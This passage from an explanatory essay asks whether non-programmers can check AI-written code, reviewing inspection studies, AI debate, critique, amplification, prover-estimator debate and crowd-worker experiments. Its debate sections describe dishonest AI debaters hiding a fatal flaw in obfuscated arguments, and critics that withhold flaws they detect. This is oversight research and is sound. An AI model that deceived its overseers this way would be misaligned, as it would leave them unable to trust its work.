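Panko's explanation is that people remember the errors they fix and cannot count the ones they miss. Someone who finds six of ten errors remembers six successes and is unaware of the other four errors. This could make an overseer more confident in a program because it had many errors.

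Careful inspection catches more errors than a glance, but it still leaves too many. In *Applying Code Inspection to Spreadsheet Testing*, Panko (1999) had 60 information systems students examine a spreadsheet with eight planted errors. Working alone, they caught 63% of the errors, or about five. In a later review, he reported an average detection rate of 60% across nine experiments with more than 1,000 participants. He also reported that people building spreadsheets make errors in an average of 3.9% of cells. If a result depends on 100 such cells and the errors are independent, there is a 98% chance that at least one is wrong. Removing 60% of the errors lowers this to about 79%.

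Knowing how to build a spreadsheet is evidently not enough to check one well. In a study of experienced spreadsheet developers that Panko describes, fewer than 60% caught even the simplest errors, fewer than one in ten caught each of the three hardest, and nobody found all 14. He also cites an experiment by Galletta and colleagues in which more experienced people inspected spreadsheets faster but found no more errors. These studies don't show whether knowing how to build a spreadsheet is necessary for checking one, because neither compares people who can build spreadsheets with people who cannot.

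### How many programs are hard to check

The main reply to these arguments is that they identify properties that are hard to check but do not show that most programs are hard to check. Someone who asks for a chart of monthly sales can compare a few bars with the figures, and if the chart is only for tomorrow's meeting, the program that draws it does not need to resist attackers or work for every possible input. Many requests to language models are probably like this, since end users often want the result once and have no further use for the program.

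Neither Wentworth nor his critics counted how many programs fall into each group, so the disagreement is partly about what kind of program people have in mind. Christiano thinks checking software is easier than writing it if the checker can use the program, get clear explanations of how it works and why, and have the producer write good tests. A non-expert can use the program, but may not be able to tell whether the explanations are true or the tests are good.

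Non-experts also have to recognize which programs they can safely judge. Suppose the accountant asks for a script that calculates everyone's pay and emails the payslips. They can check the pay against last month's figures, but they may not realize that the script also leaves a copy of every payslip in a folder that the whole company can open. An employer can reduce this danger by limiting which files a script may read or write, so that the accountant mainly has to judge the figures, but somebody who understands the danger has to set those limits.

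## The view that non-experts can check code with help from AI: debate and amplification

Proponents of the third view accept that non-experts often fail when they check code alone. They propose that AI systems look for the faults and turn each one into a question that the person can answer, because someone who would never have thought of a fault may still recognize it when it is pointed out. For example, few people would think of testing the cat-and-dog query on two students called Alice, but almost anyone can judge the result.

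Saunders, Yeh and colleagues (2022) write in *Self-critiquing models for assisting human evaluators* that methods of this kind depend on the AI's help being easier to judge than the original work. For example, confirming a bug can be easier than finding it.

### Debate

Irving, Christiano and Amodei (2018), in *AI safety via debate*, proposed a game between two AI systems:

1. Both systems receive the same question.
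2. Each states an answer.
3. They take turns making short statements, up to a limit.
4. A person reads the exchange and picks the winner.

One system's gain is the other's loss. The person's instructions might be to choose whichever system said the most useful true thing.

The judge in a debate over the wrong cat-and-dog query would not have to read SQL. One system, the defender, says the query is correct, and the other, the challenger, says it isn't. The challenger describes the two Alices, one with a dog and one with a cat, and claims the query returns Alice. If the defender denies this, the judge can run the query. If the defender says Alice belongs in the answer, the judge can reread the request and see that she doesn't. The defender's best reply is probably that no two students at this school share a first name. The judge can check this against the student list, and if it is true, the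 query does work for now.

Debate depends on lying being harder than refuting a lie, which Irving and colleagues say needs testing in each setting. Code suits debate fairly well because running a program settles many disputes. *AI safety via debate* adds that the evidence must be genuine. Two systems cannot usefully argue about whether a coin landed heads if nobody shows the coin. So the judge has to run the query, or trust whoever runs it.

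Debate can also give some evidence that a program is correct, which a single test cannot. The challenger wins by producing an input on which the program fails, so if a strong challenger cannot find one, there may be none. The strength of this evidence depends on the challenger's skill. A much stronger defender may be able to lie in ways the challenger cannot refute, so Irving and colleagues suggest using two copies of the same model.

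Debate was proposed mainly as a way to train AI systems. A system that has to defend its answers against a capable opponent should learn to give true ones, and after training, users could accept its answers without watching a debate. An accountant who wants to check a particular script would need to watch a debate about it or have good reason to trust the training.

### How far debate could reach

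The mathematical case for debate replaces the human judge with an algorithm, H, that runs in polynomial time. What H can decide about a question q depends on what it hears first:

- **Nothing.** H works out the answer alone. This covers the problems in P, which a computer can solve in polynomial time.
- **A single argument.** The answer is yes if there is some argument x that makes H(q, x) accept. This covers NP, where x might be a completed sudoku.
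- **An argument and a reply.** The answer is yes if there is some x that makes H(q, x, y) accept whatever reply y the opponent gives. This covers a class called Σ₂P, which contains NP.
- **A longer debate.** If the number of statements can grow polynomially with the size of the question, optimal play covers PSPACE, the problems that a computer can solve with a polynomial amount of memory, however long it takes.

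Most computer scientists believe that PSPACE is far larger than NP, though nobody has proved it.

A long calculation shows how a judge can settle a dispute from a few statements. Irving and colleagues use the example of counting prime numbers, but a payroll works the same way. Suppose a company has 1,024 employees and the defender gives the wrong total for their pay. The defender must also give a subtotal for each half of the staff, and the judge checks that the two add up to the total. Since the total is wrong, at least one subtotal must be wrong too, and the challenger says which. The defender then splits that half in the same way, and after ten rounds the dispute is about one employee. A company twice the size needs only one more round.

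The judge has done ten additions and checked one payslip, but still has to know what that employee should be paid. (The judge has also seen a colleague's salary. *When Honesty is Not Enough in AI Debate* (2026) warns that even honest debaters can disclose unwanted information through the transcript.)

*Debate is efficient with your time* (2026) shows that, for any problem an efficient debate can decide, the number of places in the transcript the judge has to look at grows only with the logarithm of the problem's size, so the judge needs to read little.

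Irving and colleagues call these results "analogies only." The mathematics assumes that the debaters have unlimited computing power and play perfectly, and that the judge, though limited, never makes a mistake. Human judges do make mistakes. One cause is belief bias, the tendency to judge an argument by whether its conclusion seems true. For example, a judge who is sure that first names are unique at the school may dismiss the two Alices as a trick.

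The judge may also not know what the terms in a dispute mean. *AI safety via debate* describes a hypothetical dispute over a proof thousands of pages long, in a branch of mathematics that the judge has never studied. The debaters narrow it to one inference, and the judge checks whether the conclusion follows from statements full of unfamiliar terms. This can work because "all A are B" and "this is an A" imply "this is a B" whatever A and B mean. But Irving and colleagues expect the example to leave readers uneasy, and they say that only experiments can show whether people judge such steps well.

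*Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2025) gives an example from software. One system submits a large change to a program, and a second system claims that one function returns a wrong value. The first system traces the function step by step. The second objects to a step that calls a library (ready-made code that the program relies on). The first cites the library's documentation, and the second replies that the company runs a different version of the library. The judge then only has to find out which version the company runs.

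That is a much smaller job than reading the whole change. It still suits an engineer better than an accountant, who may not know what a library version is or where to look it up. The debaters could explain that, but the accountant would then have to judge the explanation. The less a judge knows about software, the further the debate may have to go.

### Critique

The shortest useful debate has one round and one side. An AI system writes a program, a critic (the same system or another) points out a flaw, and the person decides without hearing a reply. For the cat-and-dog query, the critic would just describe the two Alices.

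Critique takes less work than a full debate and may be nearly as good. In *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*, Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026) used weaker AI models to judge code and logic problems and found that a single independent critique gave most of the benefit of debate. The critique helped only when the critic was better than the judge at telling right answers from wrong ones and the judge checked the critic's claims.

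The second condition may be hard for non-experts to meet. A critic can also raise false objections, for example that the query leaves out students who own a rabbit as well as a cat and a dog. In a debate the defender would answer this objection, but with critique alone the person has to test it by adding a student with all three pets and running the query. Someone who accepts every objection without testing it will have a high catch rate and a high over-rejection rate, like the overseer who rejects everything.

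A critic's failure to find a flaw also does not show that the program is sound. Saunders and colleagues compared how well models could tell that an answer was flawed with how well they could say what the flaw was. They found no clear sign that the gap between these abilities narrowed as models grew, which suggests that even large models have relevant knowledge they leave out of their critiques. Most of that work concerned summaries of text. If the same is true of code, a model might rate the cat-and-dog query as probably wrong without mentioning two students with the same name.

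### Amplification

In debate, the AI systems decide what to argue about. Amplification leaves that to the person. Christiano, Shlegeris and Amodei (2018), in *Supervising strong learners by amplifying weak experts*, describe it as a cycle:

1. A person receives a question that is too hard to answer alone.
2. The person puts a series of smaller questions to an AI assistant.
3. The person combines the replies into an answer to the original question.
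4. The assistant trains on that question and answer, so that it learns to give in one step what the person and the assistant produced together.
5. The person starts again with the improved assistant and harder questions.

The assistant starts by answering at random, so at first it can only learn what the person already knows. Its answers to simple questions then help the person answer slightly harder ones, and so on. To save the person's time, a second model learns to imitate how they choose questions and combine the answers. Christiano and colleagues hope the final assistant will approximate the work of an enormous team of copies of the person. The person never has to see the whole program, because each small question can concern a small part of it.

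For the cat-and-dog query and the table of three students, the person might ask:

- **Which students own a dog?** Alice Jones and Ben Lee.
- **Which students own a cat?** Alice Smith and Ben Lee.
- **Does the query match names or students?** Names.

The person works out from the first two answers that only Ben owns both animals. The query also returns Alice, so it is wrong, and the third answer explains why.

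The method can also fail in this example if the assistant gives only first names. It would list both the dog owners and the cat owners as "Alice and Ben," and the person would conclude that Alice and Ben both belong in the answer. Each reply would be true, but the person would have repeated the error in the query.

Errors also accumulate across replies. If an answer depends on three replies that are each right 95% of the time, and the errors are independent, all three are right about 86% of the time. If each of those replies depends on three others in the same way, the figure falls to 63%. Christiano and colleagues saw a milder effect in their experiments, where accuracy fell slightly with each extra level of questions. Asking the same question in several ways can catch random errors like these. It helps less when the person misunderstands the task, because the assistant learns the misunderstanding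 and repeats it when answering later questions.

The bigger difficulty for a non-expert is choosing the questions. Someone who thinks to ask "Does the query match names or students?" has already partly found the fault. This is the same objection as in the previous section.

Christiano and colleagues say their experiments don't show whether people can divide up real tasks. The experiments used five artificial problems, such as finding the shortest route through a network, and a hand-written algorithm chose the subquestions. The researchers are still optimistic because the division needn't be efficient. A person working with several copies of the assistant only has to do somewhat better than one copy alone.

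According to *AI safety via debate*, debate appears to have an advantage in how questions are chosen, because it can work even when no human could find a good enough question. The paper also suggests improving amplification by training an AI system to ask questions that expose inconsistencies in the assistant's answers. That would help the non-expert and also make amplification much more like debate.

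### Arguments with a flaw that nobody can find

The main objection to debate came from people trying to make it work. In *Debate update*, Barnes and Christiano describe tests in which people played both the debaters and the judges, often on physics questions. They blocked several ways of cheating, such as evasive answers and words that changed meaning partway through. But a dishonest debater could still build a long argument with a fatal error that was very hard to locate. They call this the obfuscated argument problem.

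It arises because someone can know that an error exists without knowing where it is. For example, if 91 were prime, dividing 2⁹⁰ by 91 would leave a remainder of 1. It leaves 64, so 91 is not prime, but this calculation doesn't reveal its factors. The factors of 91 are easy to find (7 and 13). A similar test shows that RSA-2048, a published 617-digit number, is not prime, but nobody has found its factors.

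Suppose a dishonest debater claims that RSA-2048 is prime. It divides the possible factors into ranges and says that each range contains none. The honest debater knows that at least one of these statements is false but cannot say which. Whichever range it picks, the dishonest debater divides that range again. Almost every step the judge could check is true.

The judge cannot simply trust a debater who says, "There is a mistake somewhere, but I can't find it," because a dishonest debater can say the same about a long argument that is correct. When the argument is flawed, nearly every step is still true, so the judge cannot tell it from a correct one without checking a very large number of steps.

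Barnes and Christiano don't think this example would defeat a real debate, since the honest side could explain that factoring is known to be hard. They were more worried about their physics cases. In their recipe for such arguments, the debater picks a related claim that is probably true if the debater's answer is right, and has about an even chance of being true if the answer is wrong. The debater argues for that claim, treats it as established, and repeats the process. If the answer is wrong and the claims are independent, the chance that ten of them are all true is about one in a thousand, but it's possible that neither side knows which ones are false.

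This weakens the mathematical result considerably. Barnes and Christiano say that if the debaters also have only polynomial time, the judge can trust only conclusions in a class called MA, which is roughly NP with a judge who may toss coins. Most of the apparent gain from a long debate therefore disappears. They think the problem may limit amplification too, because a person who combines hundreds of plausible replies has no better way to find the false one.

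For code, the problem matters only when the challenger cannot produce a failure. The example of the two Alices settles the argument about the cat-and-dog query, however the defender has divided that argument up. The danger is greater with a large system that an experienced engineer would distrust but could not make fail. Barnes and Christiano point out that experts are often justified in being 90% confident of a claim even when they could not write out an argument for it that a layperson could check step by step. Experts may rely on concepts the layperson lacks, or on a feel for what usually goes wrong.

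One remedy is to make the defender write everything down. *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate* (2023) gives a form of debate that an honest system can win with limited computation. Brown-Cohen and colleagues explain that, for software, this requires complete documentation of how and why every piece of the code works. *Debate, Oracles, and Obfuscated Arguments* points out that an argument a person can follow may be far too long for an AI system to write, even when the system's own calculation is short.

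### Prover-estimator debate

Brown-Cohen and colleagues propose a different remedy, in which the challenger no longer has to find the flaw. One system, the prover, defends an answer. The other, the estimator, only says how likely each part of the argument is to be true:

1. The prover divides its claim into a few subclaims.
2. The estimator gives a probability for each combination of them being true or false, and so for each subclaim.
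3. The prover picks a subclaim and says whether its probability is too high, too low or about right.
4. The two repeat this with the chosen subclaim until they reach something that a person can judge directly.

The prover gains points if the probability was wrong in the direction the prover named, and loses points if it was wrong in the other. Before the last round, the scoring compares the estimator's new probabilities with its earlier ones. In the last round, it compares the estimator's probabilities with the person's judgment.

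Suppose a program has ten parts, exactly one is faulty, and neither system can tell which. The estimator rates the program as a whole as wrong but gives each part a 90% chance of being right, which is consistent. The prover can pick a part and claim that 90% is too low. It gains 0.1 if the part is sound, which happens nine times in ten, and loses 0.9 if the part is faulty. Its average gain is zero, so the prover no longer benefits from hiding a fault where nobody can find it.

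The main theorem shows that an honest prover can win against any estimator if it can divide its argument suitably. It also shows that, for any dishonest prover, some estimator with comparable computing power can keep the prover's average score low, even when the argument is obfuscated.

For a division to be suitable, the prover must be able to answer every subquestion correctly, and the argument must be stable, meaning that small doubts about the subclaims add up to only a small doubt about the conclusion. A number ρ measures this stability. If each subclaim has at most probability ε of being wrong, the conclusion has at most probability ρε of being wrong.

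Brown-Cohen and colleagues give the example of a drug that two-thirds of studies support. A quarter of the favorable studies would have to be worthless before the majority disappeared, so ρ is 4 regardless of the number of studies. The ten-part program is much less stable. If it works only when every part works, a 10% doubt about each part can mean that the whole program is certainly wrong, as in the earlier example. Its ρ is 10, the worst value possible with ten subclaims.

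Many programs are probably like this, since one wrong line can make the result wrong. The prover can make its case more stable by supplying overlapping tests, so that no single test decides the outcome. If no stable division exists, an honest prover can lose even though both systems can identify the program as correct. This protects the user from bad programs but raises the over-rejection rate.

The theorem also has practical limits:

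- **It concerns averages.** It shows that the scores reward a prover for learning to answer correctly over many questions. It does not promise the right verdict on a particular payroll script.
- **The estimator can be expensive.** Its computing needs include a factor of 2³ᵠ, where q is the number of subclaims in a round. This is 64 for two subclaims and about a billion for ten.
- **The proof does not supply the estimator.** It shows that a good one exists, using a procedure that needs to know the right answers already. Training would have to find it some other way.

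The July 2026 version of the paper corrects an error in the main theorem of an earlier preprint. The paper contains no experiments, and Brown-Cohen and colleagues say their method mitigates obfuscation but do not claim that it eliminates it.

### How the methods compare

Zhong and colleagues used a related method, output selection, with non-programmers. A search program looks for a small input on which the candidate programs give different outputs, and the person picks the right one.

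| Method | What the person has to know | What the AI has to do | How it fails |
|---|---|---|---|
| Output selection | The right output for a small input | Propose several programs, at least one of them correct | Every candidate is wrong, no small input separates them, or the person picks the wrong output |
| Critique | How to test whether an objection is true | Find the flaw and explain it | The critic misses the flaw or cannot explain it, or the person believes a false objection |
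| Debate | Which side is right about one narrow point | Supply two systems of similar strength that can refute each other's false claims | Neither side can locate the flaw, or the judge lacks the concepts or is biased |
| Amplification | Which smaller questions to ask, and how to combine the answers | Answer small questions reliably | The person never asks the question that matters, or wrong answers accumulate |

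The payroll script that leaves a copy of every payslip in a shared folder shows why the differences can matter. Output selection would miss the problem if it displayed only the pay figures, which are the same with or without the copies. With amplification, the accountant would have to ask where the script saves its files. A critic or challenger could report the folder without being asked, and the accountant, who knows who should see a payslip, could open it to check.

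## Can untrained crowd workers say what a program should do?

Output selection, critique, debate and amplification all eventually require a person to say what should happen in some small case. If untrained people can't do that, the AI's help is wasted. Researchers began testing this on crowd workers in the early 2010s, long before language models could write useful programs.

In some of their experiments, people supplied examples by inventing an input and stating the correct output. In others, a machine chose the input and people only judged it. With the cat-and-dog query, supplying an example means thinking of the two Alices, and judging one means saying that only Ben belongs in the answer.

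### Correct examples and useful examples

Manshadi, Keenan and Allen (2012), in *Using the Crowd to Do Natural Language Programming*, proposed a way to turn English requests into programs without software that understands English. Someone describes a task, crowd workers write examples of inputs with their correct outputs, and a synthesizer looks for a program that fits the examples. They illustrate the idea with three examples:

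| Input | Output |
|---|---|
| exe-file | exe |
| alpha-betas | alpha |
| orange-mango | orange |

The first example fits a program that prints the first three characters. The second rules that program out, and the most likely remaining program prints whatever comes before the dash. But each input has only one dash, so the program might stop at the first dash or at the last. To tell these two programs apart, someone has to think of an input like "mother-in-law", for which one prints "mother" and the other prints "mother-in".

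Manshadi and colleagues collected 773 text-editing tasks, mostly from online sources such as a programming forum, and hired workers through Mechanical Turk, Amazon's marketplace for short online jobs. For each task, six workers each gave one example, at an average total cost of less than 50 cents. The instructions asked for "rich" examples, with several places where the edit applied and many where it did not. Although all the workers had high approval ratings from earlier jobs, many of the first answers were empty or gibberish, and only 59.9% of the examples were correct. The researchers then admitted only workers who had already given rich examples, and the share of correct examples rose to 96.1%.

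The screening makes a large difference if a synthesizer needs several correct examples at once. If errors are independent, all six examples for a task are correct 79% of the time at the higher rate and 5% at the lower one. Manshadi and colleagues suggest that the synthesizer could discard examples that contradict the rest, or that other workers could check them.

The researchers measured whether the examples were correct but left putting the whole system into practice for future work. Their figures therefore don't show whether the examples were enough to pick out the right programs.

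Hocquette, Langer and colleagues (2024) tested this in *Can Humans Teach Machines to Code?*, with people recruited by e-mail instead of through a crowd platform. Fourteen said they had no computer science background, though they may have written a little code, and 25 were computer science students. Each person gave up to ten examples for each of six tasks on lists of numbers. The researchers ran five synthesizers on each set, including a small language model trained on code, and tested the resulting programs on 2,000 new cases. They kept the best synthesizer's score, which makes the test generous. The table gives the programs' average accuracy, where 50% is the default score.

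| Task | No computer science background | Computer science students |
|---|---|---|
| Return the last number | 89% | 93% |
| Count the numbers | 100% | 94% |
| Add a number to the end | 95% | 95% |
| Return the largest number | 96% | 79% |
| Remove the first k numbers | 92% | 66% |
| Say whether the list is in ascending order | 85% | 74% |

Most sets of examples led to a program that scored either 100% or 50%, so an average of 92% probably means that a few people's programs failed badly. On the hardest task, recognizing a list in ascending order, none of the 14 people without a computer science background gave examples from which any synthesizer learned a perfect program, although half got a program that was at least 90% accurate.

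Most of these failures came from examples that were correct but also fit programs the participants didn't intend. One participant gave three lists in ascending order, beginning with 1, 1 and 0, and one list out of order, beginning with 3. A synthesizer produced a program that counts a list as in order if its first number is less than 2. Another participant gave two lists of four numbers as examples of "return the last number", and a synthesizer produced a program that returns the fourth number.

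People without a computer science background rarely got the outputs wrong. Apart from formatting slips, Hocquette and colleagues found errors in four of a possible 84 sets of examples from this group. In three of the four, every example contained the same mistake. One person, for instance, kept the first k numbers instead of removing them. Leaving out the wrong examples raised the score on that task from 92% to 99% but made almost no difference on the other five tasks. The remaining failures therefore seem to come from people's choice of cases.

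A researcher who knew how the synthesizers worked reached 100% on every task, usually with fewer examples. On the largest-number task, this expert gave three examples, while the people without a computer science background averaged 6.7. To teach "return the last number", the expert used a list of six numbers and an empty list. "Return the sixth number" also fits the six-number list, but it is more complicated for a synthesizer to express, so the synthesizer produced the right rule.

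Ordinary training in computer science did not help in the same way. On the full sets of examples, Hocquette and colleagues found no statistically significant difference on any task between people with and without a computer science background. After the researchers removed the wrong examples, those without the background did significantly better at one task, removing the first k numbers. They had spent longer on the survey, an average of 36 minutes compared with 21, so they may simply have taken more care.

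Hocquette and colleagues conclude that non-experts typically do not provide enough examples for a synthesizer to learn an accurate program. This fits the ascending-order task, but it seems too strong for the other five, where programs learned from the examples of people without a computer science background averaged between 89% and 100% accuracy. The participants also received no feedback, and their instructions did not mention program synthesis. Someone who saw the synthesizer return the fourth number from a longer list would probably add another example.

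### Judging strings chosen by a machine

In program boosting, developers write the programs and untrained workers judge individual cases. In *Program Boosting*, Cochran, D'Antoni and colleagues (2015) tried the method on regular expressions, which are patterns that accept some strings of characters and reject others. The four tasks were to recognize phone numbers, dates, email addresses and web addresses.

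Even skilled programmers find such patterns hard to get right. In 2010 the web developer Mathias Bynens asked his Twitter followers for a pattern that recognizes web addresses, and only one of the 12 he collected classified all his test strings correctly. The others failed on different strings, so Cochran and colleagues thought that combining several imperfect patterns might work better than using any one of them.

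*Program Boosting or Crowd-Sourcing for Correctness* (Cochran, D'Antoni and Livshits, 2013), an earlier report on the same experiments, compares the workers' job to spotting a cat in a photograph, which most people can do but few could write software to do. The researchers limited the method to programs that take one input and answer yes or no, where a layperson can tell which answer is right.

They began with 33 regular expressions. Fourteen came from Bountify, a site where developers compete to solve small coding problems for rewards that are typically $5 to $10, and the rest came from other websites. The system then took two expressions at a time and improved them as follows:

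1. It turns each expression into an automaton, a diagram of states joined by arrows. Each arrow carries a set of characters, and reading a string means following the arrows from state to state. The automaton accepts the string if the last character leads to a state marked as accepting.
2. It blends the two automata by redirecting an arrow from the first into the second and another arrow back again. The new automaton can then use a component of each, such as one developer's treatment of area codes and another's treatment of dots and dashes.
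3. It also makes small repairs. Given a string that an automaton wrongly accepts, it removes or narrows one of the arrows that the string follows. Given one that the automaton wrongly rejects, it adds a path.
4. For each new automaton, it generates strings that the automaton accepts and that together pass through every state.
5. Five Mechanical Turk workers mark each string as valid or invalid, and the majority verdict becomes a new test example.
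6. The system scores every automaton by the share of examples it classifies correctly, keeps the best ones and starts again, usually for at most ten rounds.

The strings in step 4 cover every part of a pattern. If blending has produced an automaton that accepts a phone number with two area codes, one of the strings is likely to show it. But the workers see only strings that at least one automaton accepts. If all the automata reject a valid phone number format, the workers never see it, and only the researchers' own examples could reveal the fault.

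The first version of step 4 produced random-looking strings, and workers marked nearly all of them invalid, including many valid ones. Workers in the United States were especially suspicious of web addresses containing Chinese characters. The strings looked strange, so workers behaved like the overseer who rejects everything. Cochran and colleagues changed the system to start from a familiar example and find the accepted string that differs from it by the fewest inserted, deleted or replaced characters. The new strings looked like ordinary web addresses with a stray colon or an extra letter.

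With these strings, the workers were nearly unanimous. At the lower quartile, agreement was 99% for web addresses and 100% for the other three tasks. The researchers kept a verdict only if at least 60% of the workers agreed, but when five people choose between two answers, one answer always gets at least three votes. The rule could therefore exclude a verdict only if someone failed to answer.

The judging was cheap. Workers earned 5 to 25 cents for each batch of up to 50 strings, and the average cost of improving a pair of expressions ranged from 41 cents for phone numbers to $3 for web addresses. The median run generated about seven strings for phone numbers and 72 for web addresses.

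Cochran and colleagues ran the method on 465 pairs, with and without the workers, and measured accuracy on two sets of strings. The original set contained the researchers' own examples. The expanded set came from the strings the workers had judged.

| Task | Original set: start | Without workers | With workers | Expanded set: start | Without workers | With workers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phone numbers | 80% | 90% | 90% | 79% | 88% | 91% |
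| Dates | 85% | 99% | 97% | 78% | 78% | 95% |
| Email addresses | 71% | 86% | 86% | 79% | 72% | 90% |
| Web addresses | 67% | 91% | 88% | 64% | 75% | 89% |

Averaged over the four tasks, accuracy on the original set rose from 76% to 92% without the workers and to 90% with them, so they added nothing. On the expanded set, it rose from 75% to 78% without them and to 91% with them. Cochran and colleagues report an average gain of 16.25%, which matches the rise from 75% to 91% in percentage points.

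Cochran and colleagues consider the expanded set more representative because they chose the original examples themselves and could have influenced the result. But the workers' verdicts also helped decide which automata survived, so a high score on the expanded set partly reflects the programs' growing agreement with the workers. If the workers share a mistake, the score rises as the programs come to reproduce it. The paper describes a likely example, the tendency of American workers to think that web addresses cannot contain characters from other alphabets. It reports how often the workers agreed with one another, but not how often an expert would have agreed with them.

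The results for dates are the best evidence that the workers helped. Programs improved without workers scored 99% on the 67 original examples and 78% on the expanded set, no better than the programs the method started from. Either the generated strings exposed many faults that the original examples missed, or the workers were wrong about a lot of dates. The first seems more likely, because most people know what a date looks like.

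Reading the finished programs would have been a poor substitute for these tests. One of the improved patterns for phone numbers, printed in an appendix, is dozens of lines of brackets and digits, and even the developers who wrote the original expressions would struggle to follow it.

### Stating rules and describing tasks

A worker can judge one phone number without knowing the rule for all phone numbers. Formal verification requires such rules, and it proved much harder to hand over to a crowd. *Reducing the Barriers to Writing Verified Specifications* (Schiller and Ernst, 2012) describes VeriWeb, a website that divides the work into small jobs. Each job concerns one method, a named piece of a Java program, and the worker states what must be true before or after it runs. For a method that adds an item to a queue, the item must exist beforehand, and the queue must be one item longer afterwards.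 An automatic checker then tries to prove from these conditions that the program can never stop with an unexpected error.

The test program had only 128 lines of code, and the proof needed 23 conditions. Schiller and Ernst hired 18 people through vWorker, a marketplace for freelancers, at $6 to $22 an hour. Half used VeriWeb and half used a standard programming tool. Everyone took a tutorial of about an hour and a quiz before starting. Fourteen people finished the project, eight with VeriWeb and six with the standard tool, and only one of them had passed the quiz without a mistake on the first attempt. The VeriWeb users took less time and cost less on average, but with so few people the difference was not statistically significant.

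Schiller and Ernst then offered 50 jobs on Mechanical Turk, at a randomly chosen rate of 15 to 35 cents per question. Workers got no formal tutorial, only help messages within the website. Fewer than ten people accepted a job in three days. They answered at most five questions each, and none for less than 25 cents per question. Schiller and Ernst did not try higher rates, because Mechanical Turk would then not have been a bargain compared with the hourly freelancers.

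They call the steep learning curve a major obstacle. They also suspect that people saw little point in learning an unusual job they might never meet again, and that advertising no fixed price kept some workers from finding it. Since they report no accuracy for these workers, the experiment shows that few people would learn formal verification for a dollar or so, but it gives little evidence of how well they could have done it with training and better pay.

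VeriWeb also suggested conditions, so users could often choose from a list. Schiller and Ernst argue that choosing is much faster than writing a condition from scratch and takes less creativity, but they did not measure this separately. The freelancers who used VeriWeb rated the suggestions only 3.6 out of 5 for helpfulness because some were wrong or irrelevant, and one person found that some took too much effort to understand. A suggested condition is still a rule about every possible run of the program, so judging it requires more than judging one output. When a recorded run broke a condition, VeriWeb showed the values that broke it, which gave the user a single case to look at. Four of the eight users said this helped them.

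With a language model, people can also describe what they want in ordinary English. Participants in the study by Hocquette and colleagues could only give examples, although the researchers had explained each task to them in a sentence such as "return the last element of that list." A language model given that sentence would have had much less to infer.

In *How Humans Communicate Programming Tasks in Natural Language*, Pickering, Williams and colleagues (2025) studied how well people describe what a program should do. For their first experiment, they recruited 242 crowd workers, paid them $8 each and put them in pairs. The sender in each pair received a task, such as adding up the positive numbers in a list, and explained it in their own words. The receiver worked from that explanation. Both then answered four test cases. The researchers also gave the explanations to language models, and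 in a second experiment the senders wrote directly for a language model.

People with experience in a conventional programming language such as Python tended to explain the tasks more successfully, but Pickering and colleagues say the advantage "was not overwhelming." Asking senders to add example test cases often improved the result, while letting receivers ask for clarification was less successful. Programmers were also more likely to send examples, which may explain some of their advantage.

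This is fairly encouraging for non-experts, but the senders had an easier job than most people who want a program. The researchers had already worked out what each task was, so the senders only had to communicate it. Someone who asks for a payroll script also has to decide details such as how much to pay an employee who leaves mid-month.

### Judging a case and thinking of one

These experiments suggest that people find it easier to judge a case a machine has chosen than to think of the case themselves. In the study by Hocquette and colleagues, people without a computer science background gave correct outputs nearly every time, but some left out the cases that would have ruled out a wrong program. The participants had chosen their own inputs, though, mostly short lists of small numbers. They might have made more mistakes with inputs chosen by a machine, such as when finding the largest number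 in a list of 60.

Hocquette and colleagues also trained the synthesizers on random lists with correct outputs, which indicates how well someone could do by judging randomly chosen inputs without making mistakes. The random examples were significantly better than those from people without a computer science background only when the synthesizers received two examples, not when they received three or the full sets. Compared with the computer science students' examples, random ones were better with two examples, and one of the two kinds of random list was also better with ten. A person who judges random cases may therefore do little better than one who supplies examples.

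A machine can do better than choosing at random by looking for an input on which the remaining programs disagree, as in output selection. After the participant's four lists, it could ask whether 5, 6, 7 is in ascending order. A "yes" eliminates the rule that the first number must be less than 2. Anyone who understands the request can give that answer, even though the participant did not think to include such a list.

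A direct test would give the same people the same tasks, ask them to supply examples for some and judge machine-chosen inputs for others, and compare the resulting programs. Neither Hocquette and colleagues nor Cochran and colleagues did this. Their experiments also differ in almost everything else, including the tasks, the people and the measure of success, so comparing the near-unanimous verdicts in one with the faulty programs in the other provides only weak evidence. Pickering and colleagues had senders answer test cases that the researchers had chosen, and some senders also supplied their own examples, but the purpose was to measure how well an explanation had been communicated.

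Judging can also be hard when the answer depends on a convention. Cochran and colleagues note that even experienced developers disagree about whether an email address may contain a plus sign before the @. A crowd worker can easily recognize a typical address, but would have to know the standard or guess when the address has a plus sign.

The machine also has no basis for selecting 5, 6, 7 as a question if every program treats that list as out of order. Candidate programs from a language model may all share a mistake in this way.

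## Can non-programmers pick the right program by its outputs?

The study by Zhong and colleagues, the source of the cat-and-dog query, tests this most directly. Their system, APEL, applies output selection to SQL, so people judge the outputs of queries without seeing the queries. As in program boosting, a machine picks the cases, but APEL looks for cases where programs written for the same request disagree.

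Zhong and colleagues built APEL to label training data for language models without paying database experts. The people in their study were therefore judging requests somebody else had written, and sometimes had to guess what the writer meant. Someone checking a query for their own use would not have to guess.

### How votes become probabilities

APEL works in five steps:

1. Codex, an early OpenAI model for writing code, proposes queries for a request, each with a starting probability.
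2. The system searches for a small database on which the likely queries return different outputs.
3. A person reads the request and the database and picks the right output.
4. The system raises the probability of the queries that return this output and lowers the rest.
5. The person may answer up to three such questions, and the system finally keeps the most probable query.

The more often Codex wrote a query, the higher that query's starting probability. For each request, Codex received 200 prompts and wrote 20 queries for each prompt. The system discarded queries that would not run, grouped those that gave the same outputs on 1,000 random databases, and kept the 16 largest groups. Each prompt also included up to eight other requests about the same database, along with expert-written queries that few non-programmers could supply.

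Step 4 uses Bayes' rule:

P(s | r) ∝ P(s) × P(r | s(i))

Here s is a query, i is the database, s(i) is the query's output on that database, and r is the person's answer. P(s) is the query's probability before the person answers, and P(r | s(i)) is the probability that the person would give this answer if s(i) were the right output. The symbol ∝ means that the results must still be scaled to add up to 1.

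Suppose Codex gives the wrong cat-and-dog query a probability of 0.6 and the correct one 0.4. For the table of three students, a worker can choose "Ben," "Alice and Ben" or "none of the above." Before the study, Zhong and colleagues assumed that a worker knows the answer with probability 0.7 and otherwise picks an option at random. With three options, the worker picks the right one with probability 0.7 + 0.3/3, or 0.8, and each wrong one with probability 0.1. A vote for "Ben" then has this effect:

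| Query | Before the vote | Chance of the vote if this query's output is right | Product | After the vote |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Matches first names (wrong) | 0.60 | 0.1 | 0.06 | 0.16 |
| Matches students (correct) | 0.40 | 0.8 | 0.32 | 0.84 |

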